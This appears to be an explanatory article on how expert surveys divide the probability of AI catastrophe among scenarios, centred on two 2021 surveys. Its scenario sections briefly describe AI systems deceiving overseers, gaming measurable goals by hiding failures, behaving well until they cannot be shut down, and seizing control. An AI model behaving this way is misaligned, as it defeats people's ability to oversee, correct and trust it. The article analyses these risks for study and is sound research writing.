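# How surveys divide the probability of AI catastrophe by cause and scenario

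## What it means to split the probability of an AI catastrophe

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that it will end in disaster for humanity as a whole. This estimate is informally called P(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a personal judgement, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, there is no standard method for arriving at a figure. Since 2020, several research groups have also asked AI safety researchers and other experts what kind of catastrophe they would expect if AI did lead to one. The answers split the overall probability into parts, such as one for AI systems that escape human control and another for war.

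The overall probability of an AI catastrophe is a poor guide to what people should work on. Suppose two researchers both put it at 20%. The first expects almost all of the risk to come from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. The second expects the systems to obey and worries about who will control them. Technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, bears on nearly all of the risk the first researcher sees but very little of the risk the second sees. It might even increase the risk that worries the second, since a reliably obedient system is also more useful to a terrorist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise distinguishes between scenarios with the same overall probability, because they lead to different economic growth and levels of welfare.

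A single figure can also leave unclear which scenarios it covers, while a respondent who has to split the figure must decide what to include. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk to humanity up to 2100 at about one in six, with AI contributing roughly 10 percentage points. Ord concentrates on an AI system seizing control of the future, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing power to AI systems. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a later commentary, examines his wording but does not settle how much of this the estimate includes.

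### The arithmetic

Any split depends on which outcomes count as a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes four classes of existential risk, only one of which is early extinction. In the others, people may well survive, but civilisation, for example, collapses permanently or reaches technological maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair.

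Other writers define catastrophe differently, which can change the split. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count as catastrophe extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI systems hold political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. A respondent who uses their definition will probably give gradual loss of control a smaller share than one who uses Bostrom's, even if the two agree about what will happen.

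The unconditional probability of a catastrophe is the probability that it happens at all. A conditional split starts from the assumption that an AI catastrophe has happened and gives each scenario a share, so that the shares sum to 100%. Multiplication connects the two:

unconditional probability of a scenario = overall probability × conditional share

If someone puts the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and attributes 15% of that risk to misuse, their probability of a misuse catastrophe is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3%. For someone who puts the overall risk at 2% and attributes 60% of it to misuse, the probability is 1.2%. The second person gives misuse four times the share but considers a misuse catastrophe less likely, so a conditional split alone does not show how worried someone is.

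To calculate a group's average unconditional probability of a catastrophe from misuse, researchers need to multiply each respondent's overall risk by the share that respondent assigns to misuse, then average the results. They can only do this if the same people answered both questions. Multiplying the group averages instead can give a different answer. Suppose one respondent gives an overall risk of 50% and a 10% share for misuse (5 points), and another gives 2% and 50% (1 point). Their average unconditional probability for misuse is 3%, but multiplying their average overall risk, 26%, by their average share, 30%, gives 7.8%.

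### Six scenarios

In the *superintelligence scenario*, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than humans and takes control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the best-known illustration, a thought experiment by Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The system works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use. A badly chosen goal and a lead too large for anyone to stop the system are enough to cause the catastrophe, even without malice.

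Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought failure would probably look different, and he described two alternatives in his essay *What failure looks like*. In the *influence-seeking scenario* (Part II), many AI systems that seek influence come to control the future. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because that is how it gains influence, so developers may struggle to tell it from a system that simply does its job. For years, such systems are useful, running companies and advising governments. Then a serious cyberattack or a conflict between states disrupts part of the economy. A few automated systems stop behaving as intended, others follow, and people find they cannot get rid of them.

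The *measurable-goals scenario* (Part I) may have no such moment. In it, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans gradually lose influence. In one of Christiano's examples, a city hands policing to software whose goal is to reduce complaints and raise residents' reported sense of security. Eventually the software does this by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints, while the published figures keep improving. If the same thing happens in companies, investment funds and legislatures, people end up unable to steer their society, and many will be unsure whether anything has gone wrong. Writers often group this scenario with the superintelligence and influence-seeking scenarios as forms of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain control of the future at humanity's expense.

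In the *war scenario*, humans fight one another, and AI makes the war more likely or more destructive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe one route to nuclear war. Deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. By improving the collection and processing of data, AI might allow one state to track another's submarines and missiles closely enough to destroy them. The threatened state would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system were used in the fighting.

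*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, a terrorist group with no trained biologists could make a pathogen with an AI system's help and release it in several airports at once.

The last scenario is *AI-enabled human takeover*, in which a person or group uses AI to seize or entrench power. For example, a president could replace soldiers, police officers and censors with AI systems that are loyal to him. He and his heirs would then no longer need the cooperation of the many people who could have refused earlier dictators. Everyone might survive, but LessWrong's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of an existential outcome, alongside extinction. Unlike in an AI takeover, humans, however few, remain in charge. This scenario could also count as misuse, so anyone who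 lists both has to say where it belongs.

### Scenario, cause and remedy

Surveys tend to mix categories that describe the scenario, the cause and the remedy. Among these six labels, "superintelligence" describes what happened, while "misuse" describes the cause, a person who meant harm, without specifying whether the result was a pandemic or a dictatorship. Some questionnaires also include categories such as harm from too little safety research, which point to something that could have prevented the catastrophe.

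A hypothetical scenario shows how much the answers can differ. Two states are racing to build the most capable AI system. A government laboratory in one state has a system almost ready, but its engineers ask for four more months of testing. Intelligence reports suggest that the rival will release its own system within a few weeks, so the defence ministry connects the laboratory's system to military logistics and the power grid without waiting. During training, the system acquired goals that nobody intended. It behaves well while people can still shut it down, then takes control.

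An AI takeover is a single scenario, but it can have several causes at once. One survey respondent might blame the system's goals, another the race to develop AI, and a third the ministry that cut testing short, and all of them would be right. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the common labels "accident" and "misuse" direct attention to the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer. Their example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

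A strict procedure can still assign each case to one cause. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about accountability: whether a unified group was primarily accountable for the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm. For the race story, the answers are plausibly yes, yes, yes and no, which makes it a case of "willful indifference", a category defined without reference to the system's goals. The classification is defensible, but an alignment researcher looking for cases of misalignment would not find this one.

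Any one of several remedies might also have prevented this catastrophe. Better alignment research might have given the system the intended goals. A test that exposed its hidden goals might have stopped the release, if the ministry had acted on the result. A treaty might have given both states a reason to wait. Treaties are part of governance work, which covers the laws, institutions, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. A respondent could therefore consistently believe that better alignment research would have prevented 80% of AI catastrophes and a treaty 60%. These add up to 140% because many catastrophes are counted under both remedies.

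To avoid this double counting, Cappelen and colleagues sort futures by what saves humanity rather than by how AI would destroy it. In their account, humanity survives because the science proves too hard, because governments ban the research, because powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy people, or because people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. More than one of these could hold at once. They compare this to two companies each sending a boat to a castaway, who boards one but could have been saved by either. They therefore take the safeguards in order and estimate how likely each is to work *if the earlier ones have failed*. This gives a consistent total, but the credit each safeguard receives depends on its place in the order, so the numbers do not rank the safeguards.

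### The conditions for a sum of 100%

A split sums to 100% only if its categories do not overlap and together cover everything that could happen.

Paul Christiano's estimates, reproduced in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, show how overlapping categories can inflate a total. He gives a 22% probability to AI takeover. He gives 20% to most humans dying, made up of 11% because of a takeover and 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. He gives a further 15% to humanity ruining its future in some other way, for example through a permanent dystopia. Adding 22, 20 and 15 gives 57%, which is too high because it counts the 11% for deaths in a takeover twice. Christiano instead adds only the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and gets a 46% probability (22 + 9 + 15) that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.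 Of that 46%, takeover accounts for a little under half, mass death without a takeover for about a fifth, and other ruin for about a third.

Overlap between scenarios is often harder to remove. Christiano writes that his two stories interact in practice, and that there is no clean line between a system whose measurable goal has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing that goal. He also expects an influence-seeking catastrophe to come during a period of vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, so the same catastrophe could fit both the war and the influence-seeking scenario. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, but note that these outcomes may also overlap. A survey designer can add a rule for doubtful cases, for instance that a misuse catastrophe during a war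 counts as war. The shares will then add up correctly, but their sizes will depend partly on the rule.

Gaps between categories are easier to overlook. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader said negligence fits neither label, since nobody wants the harm but "accident" sounds too innocent. Many lists would also have no place for Kasirzadeh's main proposal. She argues that smaller harms, such as misinformation and economic disruption, could wear down society's resilience over a long period until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. This could happen without an AI takeover and without anyone intending it.

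The simplest way to guarantee that a list is complete is to add an "other" option, but this gives little information if many people choose it. A complete list can also be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every harm but help no one. They judge a classification by whether it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Even careful classification can leave some cases unsorted. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the published literature, sorts risks by who or what causes them, whether the harm is intentional and when it arises. There was enough information to do this for 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86%.

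Both conditions apply to one person's answers. A summary of many people's answers may not add up to 100%, even when every individual split is valid. Suppose three respondents divide their probability between superintelligence, war and misuse, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The mean for each scenario is 33.3%, so the means add up to 100%, but the median for each is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%.

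## The 2021 survey of five catastrophe scenarios

In August 2020, three researchers asked specialists in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate what had happened. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported the answers the following June. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenarios, the best known being the superintelligence scenario. Critics had since attacked these, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that gave little detail and were not peer reviewed. It was no longer clear which scenarios specialists found plausible. Working out a scenario in detail takes a lot of time, so the researchers wanted to know which ones deserved it.

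The survey took place in August 2020, according to its authors and a participant who recalled the month when commenting on a different survey in 2021. The answers therefore predate the release of ChatGPT by more than two years. At least one later source, Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, misdates the survey to 2019.

The authors sent the questions to 135 people and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. The recipients were independent researchers or worked at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The list did not include OpenAI or DeepMind. In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) counted only two surveys of safety and governance experts like these, compared with six of AI experts more generally. Nearly everyone in the sample had chosen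 to work on these risks, so the results are weak evidence of what other AI researchers think. The 60 people who did not reply might also have answered differently.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The survey used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe was "due to AI" if it "could have been avoided had humanity's development, deployment or governance of AI been otherwise". The survey listed three kinds of case: AI causes the catastrophe directly, AI is a risk factor without which the catastrophe would not have happened, or humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

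Respondents also estimated the probability of such a catastrophe. The mean was 23% and the median 10%, falling to 12% and 5% for a catastrophe within 50 years. One of the authors gave these figures in a comment on Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), which reports a separate survey of a similar group. Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished paper, wrote in his Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The authors also asked about a world in which people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or the rationality community, the movements behind much of this research, did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate then rose to about 25%, so respondents seem to have thought that their own community's work would remove a large part of the risk.

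The format of this question may have pulled the estimates down. Respondents picked a figure from a list of 33, of which 14 were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that having so many low options made low answers look normal. Clarke explained in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021) that he used a list because people take about twice as long to answer with a sliding scale and reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply their own. A survey specialist who commented on his post did not share the general preference for lists over sliders. Social pressure may also have had an effect. The participant who remembered the August date had felt odd about answering 65% to questions where they expected respected colleagues to say 10%.

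None of this applies directly to the conditional split, which gives equal weight to someone who put the overall risk at 0.1% and someone who put it at 100%.

### The options

Respondents divided their probability among the superintelligence, influence-seeking, measurable-goals, war and misuse scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". The authors chose the five named scenarios because these had received the most attention in earlier discussions. The authors later thought that calling the first one "Superintelligence" was a mistake, since Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios.

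Several rules limited double counting. The measurable-goals scenario excluded any case in which the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred. The misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI. A catastrophe counted as war only if deliberate human actions were the immediate cause and the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI.

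The authors also asked people not to estimate the probability of any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out some guesses, but it also meant that respondents might not give an estimate for every option.

### Near-equal averages and divided individuals

Respondents rated the five named scenarios about equally likely. The median share for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Someone with no opinion who divided 100% evenly between the six options would give each one 16.7%, and the means for all five named scenarios are within two percentage points of that.

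At most 4% of respondents can have been indifferent between the scenarios, because an indifferent respondent would not have given any scenario as little as 10%. Clarke and colleagues found that 96% gave a share of 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. They also found that 77% gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% to at least two. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

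The averages were close because respondents disagreed about which scenarios were more likely. If one respondent gives war 70% and misuse 10%, and another does the reverse, the mean for both scenarios is 40%, although neither respondent thinks the two are equally likely.

The authors measured the disagreement with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between individual answers and the mean. If everyone agreed, it would be zero. For comparison, they imagined six equally large camps, each certain of a different option. The mean for any option would then be 16.7%. One sixth of respondents would be 83.3 points above it and the other five sixths would be 16.7 points below it, so the mean absolute deviation would be:

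(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 percentage points

The observed deviations were between 9 and 18 points, or roughly one to two thirds of the value for complete polarisation. For the superintelligence scenario, the deviation was 13 points, almost as large as the mean of about 16%. A quarter of respondents gave this scenario 5% or less, and a quarter 20% or more. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles reached 31 points for some of the other options.

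It is less clear whether the respondents formed camps. When Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke reported only weak correlations and warned that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones. This is some evidence against a simple division between people who worry about AI systems and people who worry about what other people might do. It does not rule out narrower camps, because even the six completely polarised camps in the authors' example would produce a correlation of only −0.2 between any two options.

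Profession explains some of the disagreement, but probably not much. Astral Codex Ten reports that people in government and policy gave somewhat larger shares to war and misuse, while technical people were more worried about misaligned systems. Alexander found the graphs hard to read but estimated the difference as something like 10% versus 15%. That is small compared with the deviations above, so people in the same profession must have disagreed a lot too.

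Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. They rated their certainty on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die), and the median was 2. Some of the spread may therefore be noise, because a person who is close to guessing could easily give a different split a week later. Each person gave only one set of answers, so the data can't distinguish noise from settled disagreement.

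### Adding up the shares

The medians do not add up to 100%. The five scenarios have medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" has a median of 20%, so the total is between 70% and 82.5%. The shortfall is mostly due to high answers. For every scenario, a few people gave a probability of 70% or more, which raised the mean but barely moved the median.

The means, by contrast, should add up to 100%. A more detailed breakdown gives 16% for superintelligence, 16% for influence-seeking, 18% for measurable goals, 26% for war and misuse together and 25% for "other", which is 100% apart from rounding. But the authors' summary puts every named scenario at 15% or more, which would give war and misuse at least 30% together and bring the total to at least 105%. The one-hour rule may explain the mismatch. If respondents left out scenarios they had not considered, each mean would come from a slightly different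 group, and the means would not have to add up to exactly 100%.

The most widely repeated result is the median of 50% for the combined share of the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control. The authors added the three shares for each respondent and then took the median of the totals. Adding the three published medians instead gives only 30% to 37.5%. Martin's estimate of around 40% for the combined share of war, misuse and "other", "going by medians", has the same problem. Going by means, that share is about half.

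The authors took the 50% to mean that AI takeover was still a common concern among researchers but far from the only one. Astral Codex Ten concludes that most people in the field give "low" odds, about 10%, to human extinction from unaligned AI. But that 10% is the median for all kinds of AI catastrophe combined, including wars, misuse and futures in which people survive. The median for extinction caused by misaligned systems cannot be higher and is probably a good deal lower.

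Alexander was also surprised that war and misuse did not get larger shares. He reasoned that even if the more speculative scenarios are right, people could use AI to destroy the world before any system became capable of taking over.

Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. The authors warn that this doesn't necessarily mean respondents doubted its premises, such as a very rapid jump in capabilities. Respondents may have come to think that something else would happen first. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who joined the field before then may have known of only one detailed scenario, and would probably have lowered its probability after learning of four more, whatever they thought of the original argument. The figure also depends on respondents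 correctly remembering their earlier views.

### What respondents meant by "other"

The "other" option received a larger share than any named scenario, so the best-known scenarios left out much of what these specialists expected. Some described the other scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up at the time, and researchers had examined the rest in less detail than the five listed.

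Martin, who had access to all the descriptions, found several themes. One was the automation of critical infrastructure, which could make society fragile or commit it to a dangerous path. Another was the slow erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. Some respondents worried about AI systems running things without human oversight, much as a bureaucracy can. Others thought AI might make the world too stable by permanently fixing a very bad social order in place. Some described systems that pursue the goals people give them and seem aligned, but cause unexpected harm. These descriptions are hard to tell apart from the measurable-goals scenario.

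At least a few of the "other" answers explicitly described variations on the three AI takeover scenarios, so the combined share of about 50% for those three underestimates AI takeover in general. If every "other" answer had described a takeover, the total would have been about 75%, so the real figure is somewhere in between. It is probably closer to 50%, since fragile infrastructure, declining institutions and permanent dictatorship do not require AI systems to take control.

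Martin built a new classification to make room for these answers. It leaves out AI takeover and sorts the remaining catastrophes by how they end:

- *War* covers extinction through weapons in an AI-driven war.
- *Decay* covers extinction through weapons in any other setting, and also cases where AI makes civilisation so fragile that it does not survive.
- *Totalitarianism* covers a permanent social order that is plainly dystopian.
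- *Non-anthropocentric disasters* are permanent orders that look acceptable but are far worse than they could have been, for example because animals or conscious AI systems go on suffering.

This splits up the survey's misuse category. A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen falls under decay, along with mass unemployment and misinformation. Martin considers war the biggest threat of the four because it is moderately plausible and has clear routes to massive destruction. He finds decay more plausible but sees no obvious path from it to an existential catastrophe, apart from the spread of dangerous weapons. He calls his ratings initial intuitions, and they are separate from the probabilities respondents gave.

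Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022) puts misaligned, power-seeking AI in one category, where the survey had three scenarios, and adds several kinds of catastrophe that the survey did not list. These include stable totalitarianism, competitive pressures that leave humanity powerless without any formal loss of control to AI, and a "lame" future in which people lock in mediocre values or institutions. It also covers ways AI could make other risks worse, for instance by damaging a society's ability to work out what is true.

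Two respondents who both feared permanent dictatorship could easily have recorded that fear under different options. Martin found descriptions of permanent dictatorship among the "other" responses. Alexander, however, gives a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent as an example of the survey's misuse scenario, and a reader of Clarke's classification suggested filing stable authoritarianism under long-term misuse. The share for misuse may therefore understate how much respondents worried about people abusing AI.

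### Objections and replies

The definition of a catastrophe due to AI drew criticism soon after publication. One reader described a scenario in which nobody has developed artificial general intelligence by 2050 and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If an aligned system would have prevented the war, the catastrophe would technically count as due to AI. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions.

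Another reader thought it a serious mistake to combine harm from too much AI with harm from too little, because the first might be a reason to shut down AI research and the second a reason to fund more of it. The authors defended the combination on the grounds that humanity could have avoided either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. They did not count losses caused by the limits of physics, which no decision could change. But Schuett called the critique justified in the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. He guessed that most participants had not had the issue in mind and that it had not distorted the results much, though he added that another reader's comment suggested it was "not irrelevant".

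If any respondents counted harm from too little AI, they would mostly have put it under "other". The war scenario, for example, covered only catastrophes that developments in AI had helped cause, so a war that AI merely failed to prevent did not qualify. One author suspected that some respondents had instead interpreted the question too narrowly, reading "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the clarifications. Anyone who did so would probably have assigned too low a probability to the measurable-goals scenario, in which people may well survive.

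The overlap between scenarios was harder to fix. Before launching the survey, the authors held about ten calls in which a tester filled it in while thinking aloud. More than once, they made a change that one tester had suggested, and the next tester recommended reversing it. According to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, the testers disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. In the final version they were not, as several respondents pointed out. For example, the descriptions did not make clear which scenario should include a takeover by influence-seeking systems during a war.

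Clarke also suspected that respondents who accepted the categories understood them differently. He called such failures "silent" because the people running a survey may add up answers to different questions without realising it. He doubted that more precise wording would have solved this, since there was no way of dividing up the possibilities that most participants would have accepted. In hindsight, he would have asked more open questions and seriously considered interviews. The survey specialist who commented on his post agreed that these methods had advantages but warned that open questions take much more effort and can make people's other answers worse.

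The authors did not preregister the study, meaning that they did not commit to hypotheses and a method of analysis before collecting the data. Clarke admits that he mostly looked at the results and hoped to find something interesting. They rewrote their conclusions after feedback that the first ones were flawed. This is a reason to be cautious about their interpretations, such as the claim that researchers should explore more scenarios, but it matters less for the medians and means.

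Critics also complained that the results did not help anyone decide what to do. The authors agreed that they had asked only what would go wrong, not which interventions would help. In 2023 one reader, Maxime Riché, tried to work out research priorities from the shares, and Clarke advised against it. He said that respondents had been very uncertain and that the scenarios do not correspond one to one with fields of work. For example, some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

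### The unpublished paper

The 2021 report was abbreviated. Clarke and colleagues offered the full results on request and said they might publish them later. Alexander discussed a paper that summer but noted that it was not public, and it does not appear to have come out since. The three authors had promised participants that nobody else would see the raw answers, which Clarke later found frustrating because they could not get help with the analysis. As a result, outsiders cannot calculate the group's average unconditional probability for each scenario. They also cannot check how many people skipped a scenario, or whether this explains why the published means do not quite add up.

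## The 2021 survey on too little research and unintended AI behaviour

In a survey in May 2021, Rob Bensinger asked for the probability of losses due to too little safety research and the probability of losses due to AI systems that do not do what people intended. Most respondents gave the second a higher probability. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff tend to be more pessimistic about AI than other safety researchers. He published the answers without names, so anyone can recalculate the results and compare each person's two answers. The individual answers and the comments beside them are good evidence against treating the difference between the two probabilities as the part of the risk that research cannot remove and assigning that part to governance.

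### An argument about a 5% estimate

The survey grew out of an online discussion in April 2021. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) had estimated a 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Bensinger objected that this meant being 95% confident that no such catastrophe would happen, which he thought was far too high. He repeated a claim he had first made in 2017 about safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He thought at least 80% of them would give a probability above 10% to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by a failure to solve technical safety problems.

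Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, offered to bet against this. Carlsmith replied that the claim was in some tension with his own evidence about researchers outside MIRI, and that he would like to see public data, especially if it separated the factors behind the risk. A year later he raised his own estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

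Bensinger originally planned to ask only about too little research, because that was the subject of his claim. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, proposed something like the second question. The two questions were not meant to be parts of a whole, and the survey did not require their answers to sum to a fixed total.

### The two questions

Both questions asked for the probability that the future would have "drastically less" value overall than it might have had. The loss had to result from humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research in the first question, and from "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second. These are unconditional probabilities, unlike the shares in the five-scenario survey.

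A note defined "enough" through a comparison: respondents were to compare our future with that of a world that differed only in putting a huge effort into technical safety research. In Bensinger's example, ten thousand top researchers, copied into software, might work together for what the copies experience as 200 years, well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board.

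That is two million researcher-years. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025, who would need more than 3,200 years to do as much work. An answer of 20% therefore means a 20% chance that our future turns out drastically worse than that other world's. It is not an estimate of what a somewhat larger research budget would achieve.

Before Bensinger released the results, he invited people on the forum to predict them and to give their own probabilities. One reader first took the question to be whether a lack of research would be the main reason for the loss, and answered 2.5%. He raised this to 4% after reading the note. He also found the comparison odd, because he thought researchers with that much time would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical. They would then start doing moral philosophy, political science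 and governance, or find ways to pass such work off as technical safety research.

The second question is about how AI systems behave, regardless of who is to blame. If a terrorist asks an AI system for a pathogen and gets one, the resulting catastrophe does not count, because the system did what the person deploying it intended. If a company releases a system without testing it, a resulting catastrophe counts only if the system did something the company did not intend. The same would be true if the company had tested the system for years.

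A single catastrophe can therefore easily fall under both questions, since the first is about too little research and the second is about unintended AI behaviour. The questions do not separate the failures of researchers from those of deployers. The takeover in the story of the two racing states falls under the second question because the AI's behaviour was unintended. It also falls under the first if two million researcher-years would have produced a system without hidden goals and the defence ministry would have used that system.

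Neither question specified how large a "drastic" loss had to be. Bensinger said afterwards that he would count the loss of 10% of the future's potential value. Another reader pointed out that Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" only for cases in which very little of the potential remains. One respondent was unsure whether to count a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, and said that their answer of 20% to both questions was a compromise between counting it and leaving it out. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he expected most AI catastrophes to destroy nearly everything of value, so the exact threshold would hardly matter. He said he would probably use a number if he ran the survey again.

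### The answers

Bensinger sent the survey to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy passed it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. Bensinger estimated that about 117 people received it, and 44 replied (38%). The number of recipients is uncertain partly because the OpenAI contact posted it in a chat channel with 85 members and had to guess how many fitted the description.

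The median answer was 20% for too little research and 30% for unintended AI behaviour. The means were about 30% and 40%. Answers ranged from 1.9% to 98% on the first question and from 2% to 98% on the second. These figures cover 43 people and exclude one respondent who gave ranges of 10–50% and 10–90%.

The table gives medians calculated from the published answers. It groups the same people first by the kind of work they said they had done a lot of, then by employer.

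| Group | People | Too little research | Unintended AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gave single figures | 43 | 20% | 30% |
| Technical safety research only | 26 | 22.5% | 35% |
| Governance or strategy only | 10 | 12% | 16.5% |
| Both kinds of work | 1 | 98% | 96% |
| Neither kind of work | 6 | 20% | 28.5% |
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another named employer | 22 | 12.5% | 26% |
| No employer given | 16 | 20% | 35% |

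Technical researchers gave higher probabilities than governance and strategy researchers, and not only because some worked at MIRI. Without the four who named MIRI as their employer, the technical medians are still 20% and 30%. But the governance group has only ten people, and they were sharply divided on the second question. Six answered between 6% and 18%, and the other four answered 50% or more. If one of the six had answered 50% instead, the group's median would have roughly doubled, to about a third.

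The labels are also imprecise. One respondent ticked neither box after wondering what "a lot" of technical research meant. Another ticked only the technical box because they were unsure whether they had done enough governance work to count.

Of the 43, 29 gave a higher probability for the second question than for the first, nine gave the same probability for both, and five gave a lower one for the second. The median gap between a person's two answers was 5 percentage points, half the distance between the two overall medians, and the mean gap was 10 points. Most respondents (25) gave answers no more than 5 points apart. Twelve had gaps of 20 points or more, and without them the mean would fall to about 2 points.

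The data do not clearly show that people who work on governance see more risk that technical research cannot remove than the technical group does. The governance group had a higher mean gap (13 points, against 8 in the technical group) but a lower median (3 points, against 5). Three people in the governance group gave gaps of 30 points or more, which raised the mean, while six gave gaps of 4 or less, which kept the median low.

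### Reasons for the gaps

Respondents could add comments, and many used them to explain why their two numbers differed. Bensinger noticed that people who gave high probabilities were more likely to leave a substantive comment, so the explanations over-represent pessimists.

The fullest explanation came from a technical researcher at MIRI who answered 26% and 66%. They gave three reasons for the 40-point gap:

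- Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever builds the decisive system might apply the solution badly or ignore it.
- Safe systems might always be less capable than unsafe ones, so that competition pushes everyone towards the unsafe ones.
- Alignment might be impossible.

The three reasons call for different responses. A law that makes developers use known safety methods would help with the first, and an agreement between competitors might help with the second. If alignment is impossible, the only way to avoid the loss may be never to build such systems. The respondent did not divide the 40 points between the three reasons, so we can't tell even from this unusually clear answer how much of the gap a law could close.

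Other respondents also worried that nobody would use the research. A governance researcher at FHI answered 10% and 12%, reasoning that people who build AGI might not follow its recommendations. A respondent from Open Philanthropy who answered 20% and 50% thought deployment work was very important and assumed it did not count as technical research.

A researcher at OpenAI answered 15% and 30%, and the answers differed only because of an ambiguity in the note. The respondent assumed that the ten thousand researchers would hand over a blueprint that the builders of AGI might not follow. If the researchers built the system themselves, the first answer would be about the same as the second.

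Another respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, thought that the imagined effort already assumed a good deal of governance. They reasoned that a civilisation that delays AGI to finish a vast research project must be willing to give up some competitive advantage, and that this willingness might remove most of the risk by itself. Bensinger had tried to rule out such side effects by stipulating that nothing else in the world would change, but that condition is hard to apply when the imagined change is so large.

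Answers also depended on how respondents read the second question. A governance researcher at FHI answered 10% and 50%, but the 50% included futures in which nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI, because AI systems would then not be doing what people wanted. On the narrow reading they considered most plausible, their second answer was more like 15%, which would cut the gap from 40 points to 5. A technical researcher at FHI answered 48% and 56%, but taking the second question literally lowered their answer to 38%, below their first answer, since the people deploying a system might want something bad.

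A respondent from MIRI, who answered 98% to the first question and 96% to the second, thought deployers might hardly care what their systems did. The respondent still counted the outcome as unintended, because the deployers would not have expected "instant death". If the respondent had not counted such cases, their second answer would have been about 85%.

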